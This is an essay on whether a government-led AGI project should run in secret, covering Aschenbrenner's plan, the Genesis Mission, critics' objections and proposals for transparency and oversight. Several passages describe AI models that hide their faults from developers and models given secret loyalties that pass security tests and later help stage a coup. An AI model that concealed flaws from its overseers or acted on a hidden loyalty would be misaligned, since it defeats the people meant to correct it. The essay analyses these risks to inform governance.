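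Aschenbrenner says a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. Competing companies cannot easily use a lead for safety work, because a lab that pauses to study a problem is overtaken by a competitor. If the American labs merged, their leaders could pause without worrying about a domestic rival.

He imagines the kind of decision they would face. Safety measurements on the current system look ambiguous, and the staff want to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulators would be too slow for such choices. He isn't confident that a government project would handle them well, only that startups would do worse.

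The extra time helps only if the project's leaders are willing to use it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules to make that more likely. Staff would have to report upward at set intervals and whenever they detected a worrying capability. The project would define in advance which risks would require work to stop, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Employees would have formal ways to dissent and stronger whistleblower protections. The project would also keep the option of abandoning its rush to AGI if evidence showed it couldn't proceed safely.

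Even without spies, Aschenbrenner thinks, the chief executive of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's cooperation if AI had replaced most of them. He says the special boards that some labs created to restrain their executives "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. A president, by contrast, faces courts, elections and generals who can refuse illegal orders, and nobody tries to check the president's control of nuclear weapons by giving companies arsenals of their own.

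This argument appeals to people who don't share his views on China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to "oligarchs".

But it is also in tension with the argument for secrecy, because courts and legislators can restrain a project only if they know what it is doing. Aschenbrenner addresses this in a footnote, noting that Congress as a whole, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. He writes that the country probably shouldn't repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. He does not explain how much the senators would learn.

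### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

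The Commission described two steps. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and would fund those contracts, though the Commission did not specify an amount. The Secretary of Defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the defense procurement rules, so that suppliers would have to fill the program's orders first.

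Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the recommendation does not mention secrecy, a state laboratory or safety. It describes a large, fast procurement program. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who was also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, in a remark quoted in the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. His reasoning supports gaining a lead but gives no reason to slow down afterwards, which is what Aschenbrenner's safety argument needs the lead for.

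### A narrower case for secret tests

Someone could reject a government AI project entirely and still want the government to keep its AI tests secret. A realistic test of a model's hacking ability may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing the test would reveal those flaws to every hacker who read it.

Adversaries can also learn from a published test what the government isn't checking for. Suppose the NSA tested whether models could break into office networks but not whether they could take over the controllers that run water pumps. A foreign intelligence service that read the test would know to try the pumps, since American officials would have had less warning of what a model could do there. Developers could also exploit a published test by training a model on the questions or teaching it to fail them.

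These are good reasons to hide test questions, and perhaps the pass mark. They don't justify hiding who runs the test, which models took it or how officials choose the companies that get early access. An examination board publishes its syllabus, even though it keeps the questions secret until the exam. Most of the review framework that officials refused to release in August 2026 seems, from participants' descriptions, to have been comparable to a syllabus.

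### Three ways to build it

Supporters of a government-led AI project disagree about what it should look like, and the choice affects how much Congress would have to approve.

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | What Congress would have to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Officials answering to the president | Taxpayers | The budget, and any takeover of private companies |
| Contracts and compelled cooperation | Company executives, within limits that officials set | Mainly investors and customers, with some public contracts | Little at first, because many powers already exist; new laws for licensing or forced ownership |
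| Multinational project | A joint body of the member governments | The member states | Its share of the budget, and any legal changes needed to share secrets |

A state laboratory would give officials the most direct control, but building one would probably mean hiring away or taking over the companies' staff, models and computers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners for anything it took. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) considers full nationalization unlikely. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when they wrote, and had tied their AI labs tightly to the rest of their businesses.

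Cheng and Katzke instead expect "soft nationalization", in which officials gradually take more control without taking ownership. They list 13 groups of policy tools. At the mild end, the government buys services or places a liaison officer inside a lab. Further along, it requires clearances for researchers, classifies some of their work, approves their customers or takes a "golden share", which lets its holder veto major decisions. At the far end, it controls the supply of computing power or buys the company. Cheng and Katzke describe these tools without recommending them.

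In one scenario, American intelligence agencies learn in 2029 that China has built swarms of autonomous drones. Washington responds by requiring labs to devote substantial resources to military AI, giving key staff security clearances, putting its representatives on the labs' boards and requiring permits for advanced chips. The companies still have private shareholders, but officials have a say in most of the important decisions.

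A reader of the essay objected that its label covers too much, since government contracts and inspections are ordinary in many industries. The essay's authors largely agreed. The idea is still useful because it shows how a government-led project could develop without anyone voting to create one. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the president can change export controls or use emergency economic powers without asking Congress, whereas nationalization would require its approval.

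Aschenbrenner's plan is closer to Cheng and Katzke's soft nationalization than they suggest. He says it need not involve literal nationalization, though they present it as nationalizing all frontier AI research. He expects the government, the labs and the cloud companies to form a joint venture, which would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He estimates that Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars. The main difference is that he expects the leading labs to merge. Soft nationalization could leave them separate and still racing each other, so officials would gain control but not the freedom to pause, which his safety argument depends on.

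Aschenbrenner models a multinational project on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without both countries' consent. He would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members. These allies would bring money, researchers and control of the chip supply chain, and could restrain what the United States did with the result. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

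The Quebec Agreement also shows the danger of leaving legislators out. Congress did not know its terms when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain. An ally that joined a secret AI pact today would run the same risk. A formal treaty would instead require the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

### The Genesis Mission and other steps so far

As of late November 2026, events in the United States look more like soft nationalization than Aschenbrenner's Project. His forecast could still come true by 2028, but no labs have merged, and Congress has not created the program the Commission wanted. Officials have used several of the tools on Cheng and Katzke's list, including early access to unreleased models and approval of some customers.

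The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the current public debate about nationalization to a dispute earlier in 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI. According to Claw Times, a little-known site summarizing an article in The Atlantic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company hand over its technology on the government's terms. Opponents of nationalization have also organized. In June, Adam Thierer described calls for government ownership as one of many attempts to put new technologies under political control, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

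The Energy Department's Genesis Mission sounds more like a national AI project than any other federal program, but its purpose is to use AI in science. Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department must connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, train models for particular fields of science and build AI agents that test hypotheses. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes the goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

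The Genesis Mission projects are mostly applied science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 in the first year. ("Super intelligence" here is just the new official term for AI.) ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes the 12 larger awards announced in October, which fund work including a computer simulation of a fusion device, ways to extract rare earths, and tools for designing specialized chips.

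The government doesn't control the participating companies, either. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, research teams typically keep ownership of what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it. Companies contribute computing power and access to their models, but they still develop their frontier models independently.

The Genesis Mission's budget is far too small for a race to AGI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of US GDP at their peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed a little over $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion. The White House requested $1.2 billion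 for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million, less than half a percent of that $100 billion. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, denies claims that it is taking money from the department's other research.

Genesis does have some of the parts that a secret project would need. Trump's order requires the platform to follow classification rules and the department to vet everyone who uses it. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, where many staff hold clearances. It reports on the mission to the president each year and isn't required to send the report to Congress or publish it. So far, though, the department has announced its awards publicly, and Gil has been giving demonstrations to congressional committees, hoping for a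 larger budget. He told FedScoop that Genesis could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

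## The case against deciding about advanced AI in secret

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a small group of cleared people using a secret lead wisely. Critics doubt that they would and raise three independent objections. The group may make mistakes that outsiders would have caught. Its members may use their position to take power. Even if they are able and honest, they may have no right to settle these questions for everyone else. Giving clearances to a few hundred more experts would help catch mistakes, but voters still wouldn't know what the experts were deciding.

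### Mistakes that outsiders would have caught

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the argument about mistakes in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that new AI capabilities at the time typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them. He expects this gap to grow once a company has AGI, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown. They will also need fewer people who might talk, since AGI can do research itself.

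His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can yet predict or measure what goals a model ends up with after training.
2. Some faulty models will try to stop people from noticing or fixing the fault. Once such a model has wide access and is more capable than its makers, one failure of this kind could be catastrophic.
3. Secrecy leaves a few dozen people to look for these faults, because every outside expert is a possible leak.
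4. The leaders who read the findings have strong motives to believe that they haven't taken huge risks.

He concludes that the most likely outcome is a superhuman AI with goals its makers didn't intend, run by people who think it is safe. A footnote gives percentages for the ways this could happen, but they aren't much use because they add up to 95 and two of the labels don't match his own list of categories.

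To support the first premise, Kokotajlo compares AI with rockets. SpaceX has the laws of physics, decades of measurements and detailed simulations, but its Starship rockets still blew up in test after test. The engineers found each fault and tried again. AI researchers have no comparable laws linking a model's training to its goals. If a model hides its fault, there is also no explosion to reveal it, so the researchers may never learn that they need to try again.

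Kokotajlo's example from the Manhattan Project can also support secrecy. Some of the project's physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Working in secret, a small group did the calculations, argued for a while and correctly decided that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". If researchers learn to measure a model's goals reliably, a small group could perhaps judge the risk as well as the physicists did.

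The review framework of August 2026 is a modest example of the problem. Company staff left the White House briefing without a usable definition of a covered model. If officials had published a draft for comment, someone would probably have complained about the lack of one within days.

Kokotajlo proposes that a company whose models pass a set score on agreed benchmarks should publish the best results of its internal models and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models over the internet. He does not want developers to publish model weights, because terrorists could use them. The company should also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why it thinks it isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticize that document without asking permission. He thinks these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for faults,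 though the same few people would still make the decisions.

He used to oppose this kind of openness because he expected it to make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

The best reply, which readers on the forum LessWrong made to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, is that disclosure would speed up other American companies. These companies probably spy on each other less well than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure would tell them things they didn't know. Published scores would show which lines of research work and help competitors raise money. Competitors could also train their own models on the disclosed model's answers.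 The two sides disagree partly about how large the speedup would be, and nobody in the exchange has measured it.

This reply is strongest against publishing scores and giving outsiders access to unreleased models. It is weaker against publishing the safety case, since an argument about why a model is safe does little to help anyone build a stronger model. A compromise would be to publish only the safety case, but then outsiders could check its reasoning but could not check its evidence.

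### Nobody left to notice or refuse

People who seize a country have always needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this need. They describe three ways it could happen:

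- Leaders of a government or an army replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Developers give a model a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- A few senior people keep exclusive access to superhuman skill at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, and use it to gain power step by step.

Secrecy is only part of the problem, because automation would remove the people who might refuse orders even in a completely open project. But secrecy also removes people who might notice what is happening. That matters most for hidden loyalties in a model, because finding one takes technical skill, access to the model and independence from whoever planted it. The point about automation also weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that generals who can refuse illegal orders would restrain a president, since they could do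 much less if the army consisted mostly of machines.

Kokotajlo adds a reason to expect that whistleblowers would fail. If a project's leaders kept the president uninformed, an employee who spoke up might get the project shut down, so the leaders have a motive to bring the president in early and ask for his help with security. When somebody later talks, the president's first thought will be "Traitor!" Kokotajlo also describes abuses well short of a coup. For example, leaders who made reckless decisions during development may fear being put on trial and could ask their AI how to avoid it.

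A government-led project would probably strengthen these effects if it replaced several competing developers with one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is about the number of projects, not secrecy as such, since a single project could in principle publish a great deal. But rival developers have the skill to expose each other's wrongdoing and a commercial motive to do so. They also compete to sell good models to the public, which spreads the technology more widely. And because there is only one president, a single project would be closer to the White House than any of several companies would be.

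Forethought considers ways to make a single project safer. The project could be open about its models' abilities and its own analysis of the risks. It might do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. But all this would be a "matter of policy, not competitive survival". A monopoly may lose nothing by dropping its own rules, unlike a company that loses customers when it stops selling good products. Sharing the models also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to put the best models on networks that ordinary customers can't reach.

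Forethought's research note calls the overall effect of centralizing "very unclear", though its best guess is that centralizing would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The note says this guess could be wrong if a government can protect one project from spies but not several, if regulators fail to stop several Western projects from neglecting safety as they race, or if the danger of losing control of AI outweighs the danger of tyranny. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals, below 10 percent, so a reader with a much higher estimate could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project.

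A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* replies that openness would only move the power elsewhere. If developers told the president, he would end up in control, and if they told the public and tried to set up a democratic process, the government would take it over. This seems too pessimistic about the period before anyone has overwhelming power, when legislators and courts could still act on what they learn. The objection is harder to answer for the period afterwards. The power argument therefore supports disclosure far more strongly early in development than after a system that gives someone such power exists.

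### What citizens cannot authorize

The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl would have objected to the secret group even if it made no mistakes and never abused its position. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he discussed "guardianship", the idea, which goes back to Plato, that a specially qualified minority should govern because it knows best. Dahl thought Americans had let nuclear weapons pass into the hands of such guardians without ever deciding to.

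His case against guardianship is that expertise doesn't give anyone the right to decide for everyone else. A physicist can estimate how many people a weapon would kill. But whether a country should threaten to use it, and what risks its people should bear to deter an enemy, are moral judgments, and neither physicists nor generals have special skill at those. In a democracy, the right to decide has to come from citizens, who can't knowingly grant it over choices they have never heard of.

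Many of the decisions on Kokotajlo's list for an AGI project need more than technical expertise. Should the AI always obey its makers, or should it alert the public if they become corrupt? Whose side should it take if the company and the government disagree? If a redesign would let people read the model's thoughts but make it weaker, is that worth the time and money? What should the project do if the model claims to be conscious? More computer science wouldn't settle the first two questions, and it would help only partly with the others.

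An essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2026) makes a similar argument about secrecy in general. It says people can't hold officials to account for acts they don't know about, and they stop being co-authors of the policies that govern them. The essay accepts that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but asks whether that is enough to make it legitimate.

*Democratic Secrecy* (1999), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, gives the best reply. Democracy needs publicity, but some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in public. Thompson held that this conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself", as Rahul Sagar quotes him in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). Citizens can resolve part of it by openly debating and approving the rules for keeping secrets. For example, drivers don't know which cars are unmarked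 police cars, but they know that the police use them, and they can vote for someone who promises to stop it.

Thompson's answer works well for a policy with a stable general description, like the use of unmarked cars, but less well for AI, where so much more is unknown. A voter who approves of "secret tests of dangerous models" in 2026 may be approving a hacking benchmark. By 2028 the same words could cover a decision about whether to let an AI command troops. Consent to a rule means little if the people who gave it couldn't have pictured what officials would do under it.

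A looser version of the reply requires only that citizens *would* consent. Thompson remarks that secret policies may be ones citizens would accept "if they had the opportunity", which *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* reads as a possible appeal to hypothetical consent. But officials can easily persuade themselves that the public would agree with them. The practical remedy, according to the legal philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is for officials to expect their policies to become public, since they are then most likely to make policies that could survive publicity.

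Even citizens who openly approved a good rule would need a way to find out whether officials were following it. Sagar asks how they could detect abuse when the evidence is secret. Thompson's reply shows that secrecy can be compatible with consent, but somebody outside the secret group would still need to check compliance.

### Whether a secret project provokes the race it fears

The objections so far concern a country's own citizens. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence would also make the country less safe from its rivals. They accept two assumptions that supporters of a race make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act to survive. They then ask what a rival would do if it learned of an American project.

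Better security around a secret AI project makes theft by a rival state less likely but an attack more likely. If the rival's spies can get in, it steals the work and keeps pace. If they can't, the rival faces permanent defeat and may attack the data centers before the system is finished. It might think that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would not start a nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States couldn't escape this dilemma by hiding the project, because a project of that size would show up in its energy use, supply chains, construction sites and researchers' movements. Foreign governments would probably notice. Ordinary Americans would have less chance to, and Katzke and Futerman expect the system to be developed "in secret, and without public input". A rival might also hold off if it thought it could still win, but the race would then be so close that neither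 country could spare time for safety.

Many people describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think this race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Their illustrative payoffs, with higher numbers better, come to this:

| | China holds back | China builds |
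|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US builds** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the US thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from building. Holding back is better for the US whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even rough inspections could give it enough confidence to hold back.

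But the result depends heavily on giving being left behind a payoff of zero. If it is much worse than racing, say −50, the US needs to be about 86 percent sure that China will hold back before it does the same. People who believe advanced AI would bring a decisive military advantage may well think being left behind is that bad. Katzke and Futerman answer that racing could also end in war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home, so a country that races has little to gain over one that is left behind. The two sides disagree about how bad those risks are, and the game can't settle that.

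Secrecy makes a government less confident that its rival will keep an agreement. If it can't see what the rival is doing, it has to guess, and a frightened government will guess badly. Inspection carries its own risk, since inspectors may learn military secrets as well as whether a country is keeping the agreement. Katzke and Futerman think this risk would be low for superintelligence because the largest data centers are easy to identify. They admit that it would rise if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites or to do it with much less computing power.

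*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Kokotajlo's post challenges part of this argument. If rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, an American project would provoke little extra effort, though it might still provoke an attack. Forethought's note predicts that a single Western project would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal model weights, but says this prediction could easily be wrong. All these writers doubt that an American project could stay hidden from China for long, and that doubt is harder to dismiss than their forecasts about how China would respond.

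### Hickok's objections to Executive Order 14409

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok (2026) raised several of these objections about a much smaller case. Hickok, president of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote on June 17, 15 days after Trump signed the order.

She grants that a public benchmark would help adversaries, but she doubts that the right people will know enough. Staff at AI companies who lack clearances may not learn how their own models scored. Many of the security professionals who protect American infrastructure won't know either, although they would have to defend against such a model. Academics and smaller AI companies can't tell how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. This is close to Kokotajlo's worry about mistakes, applied to a test of hacking ability.

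Hickok's worry about power is favoritism, not coups. The review is voluntary, so it depends on companies going along with the administration, and an intelligence agency helps decide which outside organizations get the best models early. She thinks the administration can use this to "make winners and losers". There is no public evidence that it has, but because the partner lists are unpublished, a company that lost out for political reasons would struggle to prove it.

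On accountability, she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The second objection is weaker because the office can start an audit without an executive order. She also writes that outsiders can't use freedom of information requests to get the criteria or results. In practice, she has been right so far. The Freedom of Information Act still applies to the agencies involved, but the government has since refused to release any of the 30 framework records it found.

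Hickok compares the system with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish criteria, take comments or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison has limits, since published AI tests could help someone cause harm in a way that published drug trials don't, and a drug regulator, unlike the NSA, can refuse to approve a product. Still, officials could take public comments on how they choose early-access partners, or let a company appeal a decision, without revealing any test questions.

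Hickok would have preferred a public standard run by CAISI, the civilian testing center. Days after the order, news reports said the administration had asked the center to "stop issuing public reports of its model assessments". She cites this as evidence that the secrecy would spread beyond the NSA. The center did stop publishing, and because its work covered more than hacking, protecting hacking tests can't fully explain why.

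She also predicts that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and that few foreign businesses will want to depend on models that Washington can have "unplugged overnight". She was writing five days after the Anthropic suspension. The government imposed that suspension under export control powers rather than the June order, so a more open review process would not have prevented it.

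## The case for secrecy under stronger outside checks

Like Hickok, other critics of the administration concede that publishing a hacking test would help adversaries. They would let officials keep some facts secret but require them to publish the rules, thresholds and outcomes. People with security clearances who work outside the deciding agency would check the rest. Voters couldn't read the test questions, but they would know what triggers a test and how each one came out.

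This middle position partly meets all three objections to secrecy. Outside checkers can catch mistakes, and citizens can debate published rules and vote on them, as Thompson proposed. The position is weakest against abuse of power, because officials who want to misuse a secret program may be able to dismiss the people checking it, withhold information from them or stop them from reporting what they find.

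### A black box inside a black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who was a legal adviser at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, argues for new checks in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). In a podcast interview (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, *The Double Black Box*, 2025), she explained that the outer box is the ordinary secrecy of national security work and the inner box is the AI system. Engineers can see a model's inputs and outputs, but they usually can't trace why it gave a particular answer.

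Deeks imagines an AI system that finds a hidden missile site in the mountains and, on another occasion, leads the military to bomb a village by mistake. A congressional committee can get past the secrecy by calling an official to a closed hearing, but the official may not know why the system chose the village. Members can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until the story makes sense. That approach may not work with a model, because it may generate a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer.

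She wants to protect four "public law values": officials should act lawfully, act competently, give reasons for their decisions and answer for the results. She chose values about how the government decides because people who disagree about whether the United States should build a weapon may still agree on how officials should make that choice.

Deeks's main proposal is a statute modeled on the rules for covert action. National security agencies and their lawyers would recommend a very high-risk use of AI, and the president would have to approve it personally, then notify Congress and keep it informed. She also wants Congress to ban AI from nuclear command and control and to set up a Joint Committee on AI. Outside Congress, she suggests creating an expert board with access to secrets and having the military tell the public more about why and how it uses AI. Allies who share secrets with the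 United States could also insist on caution, but she expects little from the courts.

Deeks concedes that none of these checks directly shows how an AI system reaches its results. But if committees always ask for an explanation, officials have a reason to buy systems whose results can be explained. Congress can also withhold money for a system until its error rate falls.

Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people are black boxes too, and that a well-trained system might follow the laws of war more reliably than a soldier. She replied by citing an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to write software that enforces a speed limit. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, partly because the programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether to allow for the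 weather.

The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models must involve choices such as whether a model counts as dangerous if it breaks into a network only once in a hundred attempts, or only with an expert's help. Someone outside the agency could usefully argue about those choices without seeing the test questions.

Most of Deeks's book is about AI that agencies themselves use in weapons, surveillance or hacking, and she assumed that AGI was not imminent. In the interview she said that AGI would probably make the double black box worse. At a panel reported in Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*, Georgetown's Martin Lederman doubted that generally accurate AI is fundamentally different from the secret techniques intelligence agencies already use. He also thought that executive branch lawyers could no longer restrain a president who fires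 people for unwelcome intelligence. Deeks had also become more pessimistic about technology companies, which seemed less interested in ethics than when she began writing.

### What Congress would need to be told

Faiza Patel, who co-directs the national security program at the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, agrees with Deeks's diagnosis but doubts some of the remedies. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), she points out that the covert action model assumes separate, identifiable acts, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to define which of the system's decisions or failures require notice, and then decide whether members should see the training data, an inventory of outputs, case studies or simulations. Members and their aides might still lack the expertise to judge this material.

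This criticism matters less for the review of companies' models, where officials decide at a particular moment that a model is covered, that a bank may have it early or that a company must suspend it. Each decision could trigger a notice to Congress. The problem Patel raises would fully apply to a government-led AI project, because staff would be training and using models continuously.

Patel also thinks the military's public explanations could be boilerplate. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate" or specifying who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. She wanted Deeks to assess rules like this one, which the executive branch has written for itself. She sees little chance that AI companies will restrain the agencies, since the companies are pushing for military use of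 AI and warning against regulation.

Patel would prefer that Congress specify what agencies must release. It has already done so for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret. Officials must review the court's significant opinions for declassification, and the redacted versions have shown the public how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. Patel suggests the same review for the inventories of high-impact AI systems that Biden's October 2024 memorandum required. She also wants agencies' internal watchdogs to have a minimum number of staff and to be able to communicate directly with the committees.

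### Bit lengths and secret methods

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) uses export controls as a model for how much of a security review the government can publish without revealing the test. For decades the government has published technical thresholds for products that need an export license, such as encryption key length in bits, while keeping its methods of assessing those products classified.

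For common kinds of encryption, the Commerce Department's control list has long set the threshold at a key length of 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the time it takes to guess a key by brute force. An exporter can tell which rules apply from the key length in its own design, so the NSA doesn't have to reveal how it breaks codes.

The analogy is weaker for AI, because no number in a model's design shows how well it can hack. The nearest equivalent is the computing power used in training, which a company knows before it starts. De Mooy puts the previous federal threshold at 10²⁶ calculations and the European Union's at 10²⁵. But developers can stay just under the line, find more efficient methods or improve a finished model with further training that uses little computing power. If Aschenbrenner is right that better methods save half an order of magnitude a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations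 would need only 10²⁵ two years later. De Mooy would therefore use a published figure only to choose which models to examine, and then test what those models can do.

Publishing where a line is drawn can also reveal secret information. In the 1990s many people guessed, probably correctly, that Washington allowed exports of weak encryption because the NSA could break it. A public statement that the review covers "automated attacks on industrial equipment" would reveal less, since foreign governments can already guess that Americans worry about such attacks.

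De Mooy would also set a fixed deadline for the review, and the company could release its model if the government missed it. She points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went through a two-week restricted rollout in the summer of 2026 although nobody had defined when the period began or what would justify an extension. Officials would have to give written reasons for choosing one of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. The company could appeal to a different government authority.

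The table below applies her division between public rules and secret methods to the whole review. She does not propose a date for every item, so some of the timings extend her idea.

| Kind of fact | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority, screening threshold, kinds of ability tested | Everyone | Before the first review |
| Test questions, unfixed software flaws, exact pass mark | NSA testers and cleared outside assessors; intelligence and armed services committees | While the test is in use; public once the NSA retires it and someone has fixed the flaws |
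| That a review of a named model has begun | The developer and the committees | The same day; public when the review ends |
| Outcome and general reasons | Everyone | When the review ends, or at once if officials restrict the model |
| Detailed weaknesses of the model | The developer's cleared staff, assessors and committees | When the testers find them; public only after a fix |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Everyone | Before officials approve anyone |
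| Names of trusted partners | Committees and congressional auditors | On approval; public when the model goes on general release |
| Reasons for rejecting a partner | The rejected organization and the developer | With the decision |
| Number, length and outcomes of reviews | Everyone | Every year |

Partner names are published late because hackers might attack a power company if they knew it had an unreleased model. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, would do much better under these rules. It would know before training whether to expect a review, and the three customers that officials rejected would learn why. The public could tell from the news in April whether its model had passed.

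### Six checks and how to get around them

Publishing the rules doesn't show that officials follow them. Six kinds of check could help.

Unclassified summaries are the easiest outside check to provide, and they can reach voters directly. An agency can defeat them with vague language that commits it to nothing. That is harder if a statute requires the agency to report the number, length and outcomes of its reviews, as De Mooy suggests, because a missing number is easier to spot than a vague sentence. Summaries can't force anyone to change a decision, though, and an agency could still report a false or misleading count.

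Mandatory notice gives the facts to committees in Congress, which can subpoena witnesses, block nominees and withhold funding. But a president can weaken this check by sending the notice late, limiting it to a few leaders or deciding that an event falls outside the definition. Members who receive classified notice also can't explain their objections in public. The intelligence committees have run into all of these problems.

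The White House recently found another way to control what Congress learns. Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that an order of November 20 requires federal contractors to consult the administration about questions from Congress and withhold whatever the White House considers privileged. Agencies also need White House approval before agreeing to appear at a hearing. According to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, contractors who disobey could lose their contracts and be barred from new ones. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the order "clearly unconstitutional". Unless a court strikes it down, an AI company with a federal contract risks losing that contract if it shows a committee the emails in which officials approved its trusted partners.

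Most large agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal right to see the agency's records and a duty to report serious problems to Congress. An inspector general could compare the NSA's written reasons with its test results without anyone declassifying either. But the Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds if he explains himself to Congress, and presidents can fire inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen without giving Congress the legally required notice. The Executive Office of the President has no inspector general, though it includes the Office of the National Cyber Director, which seems to have handled the partner lists.

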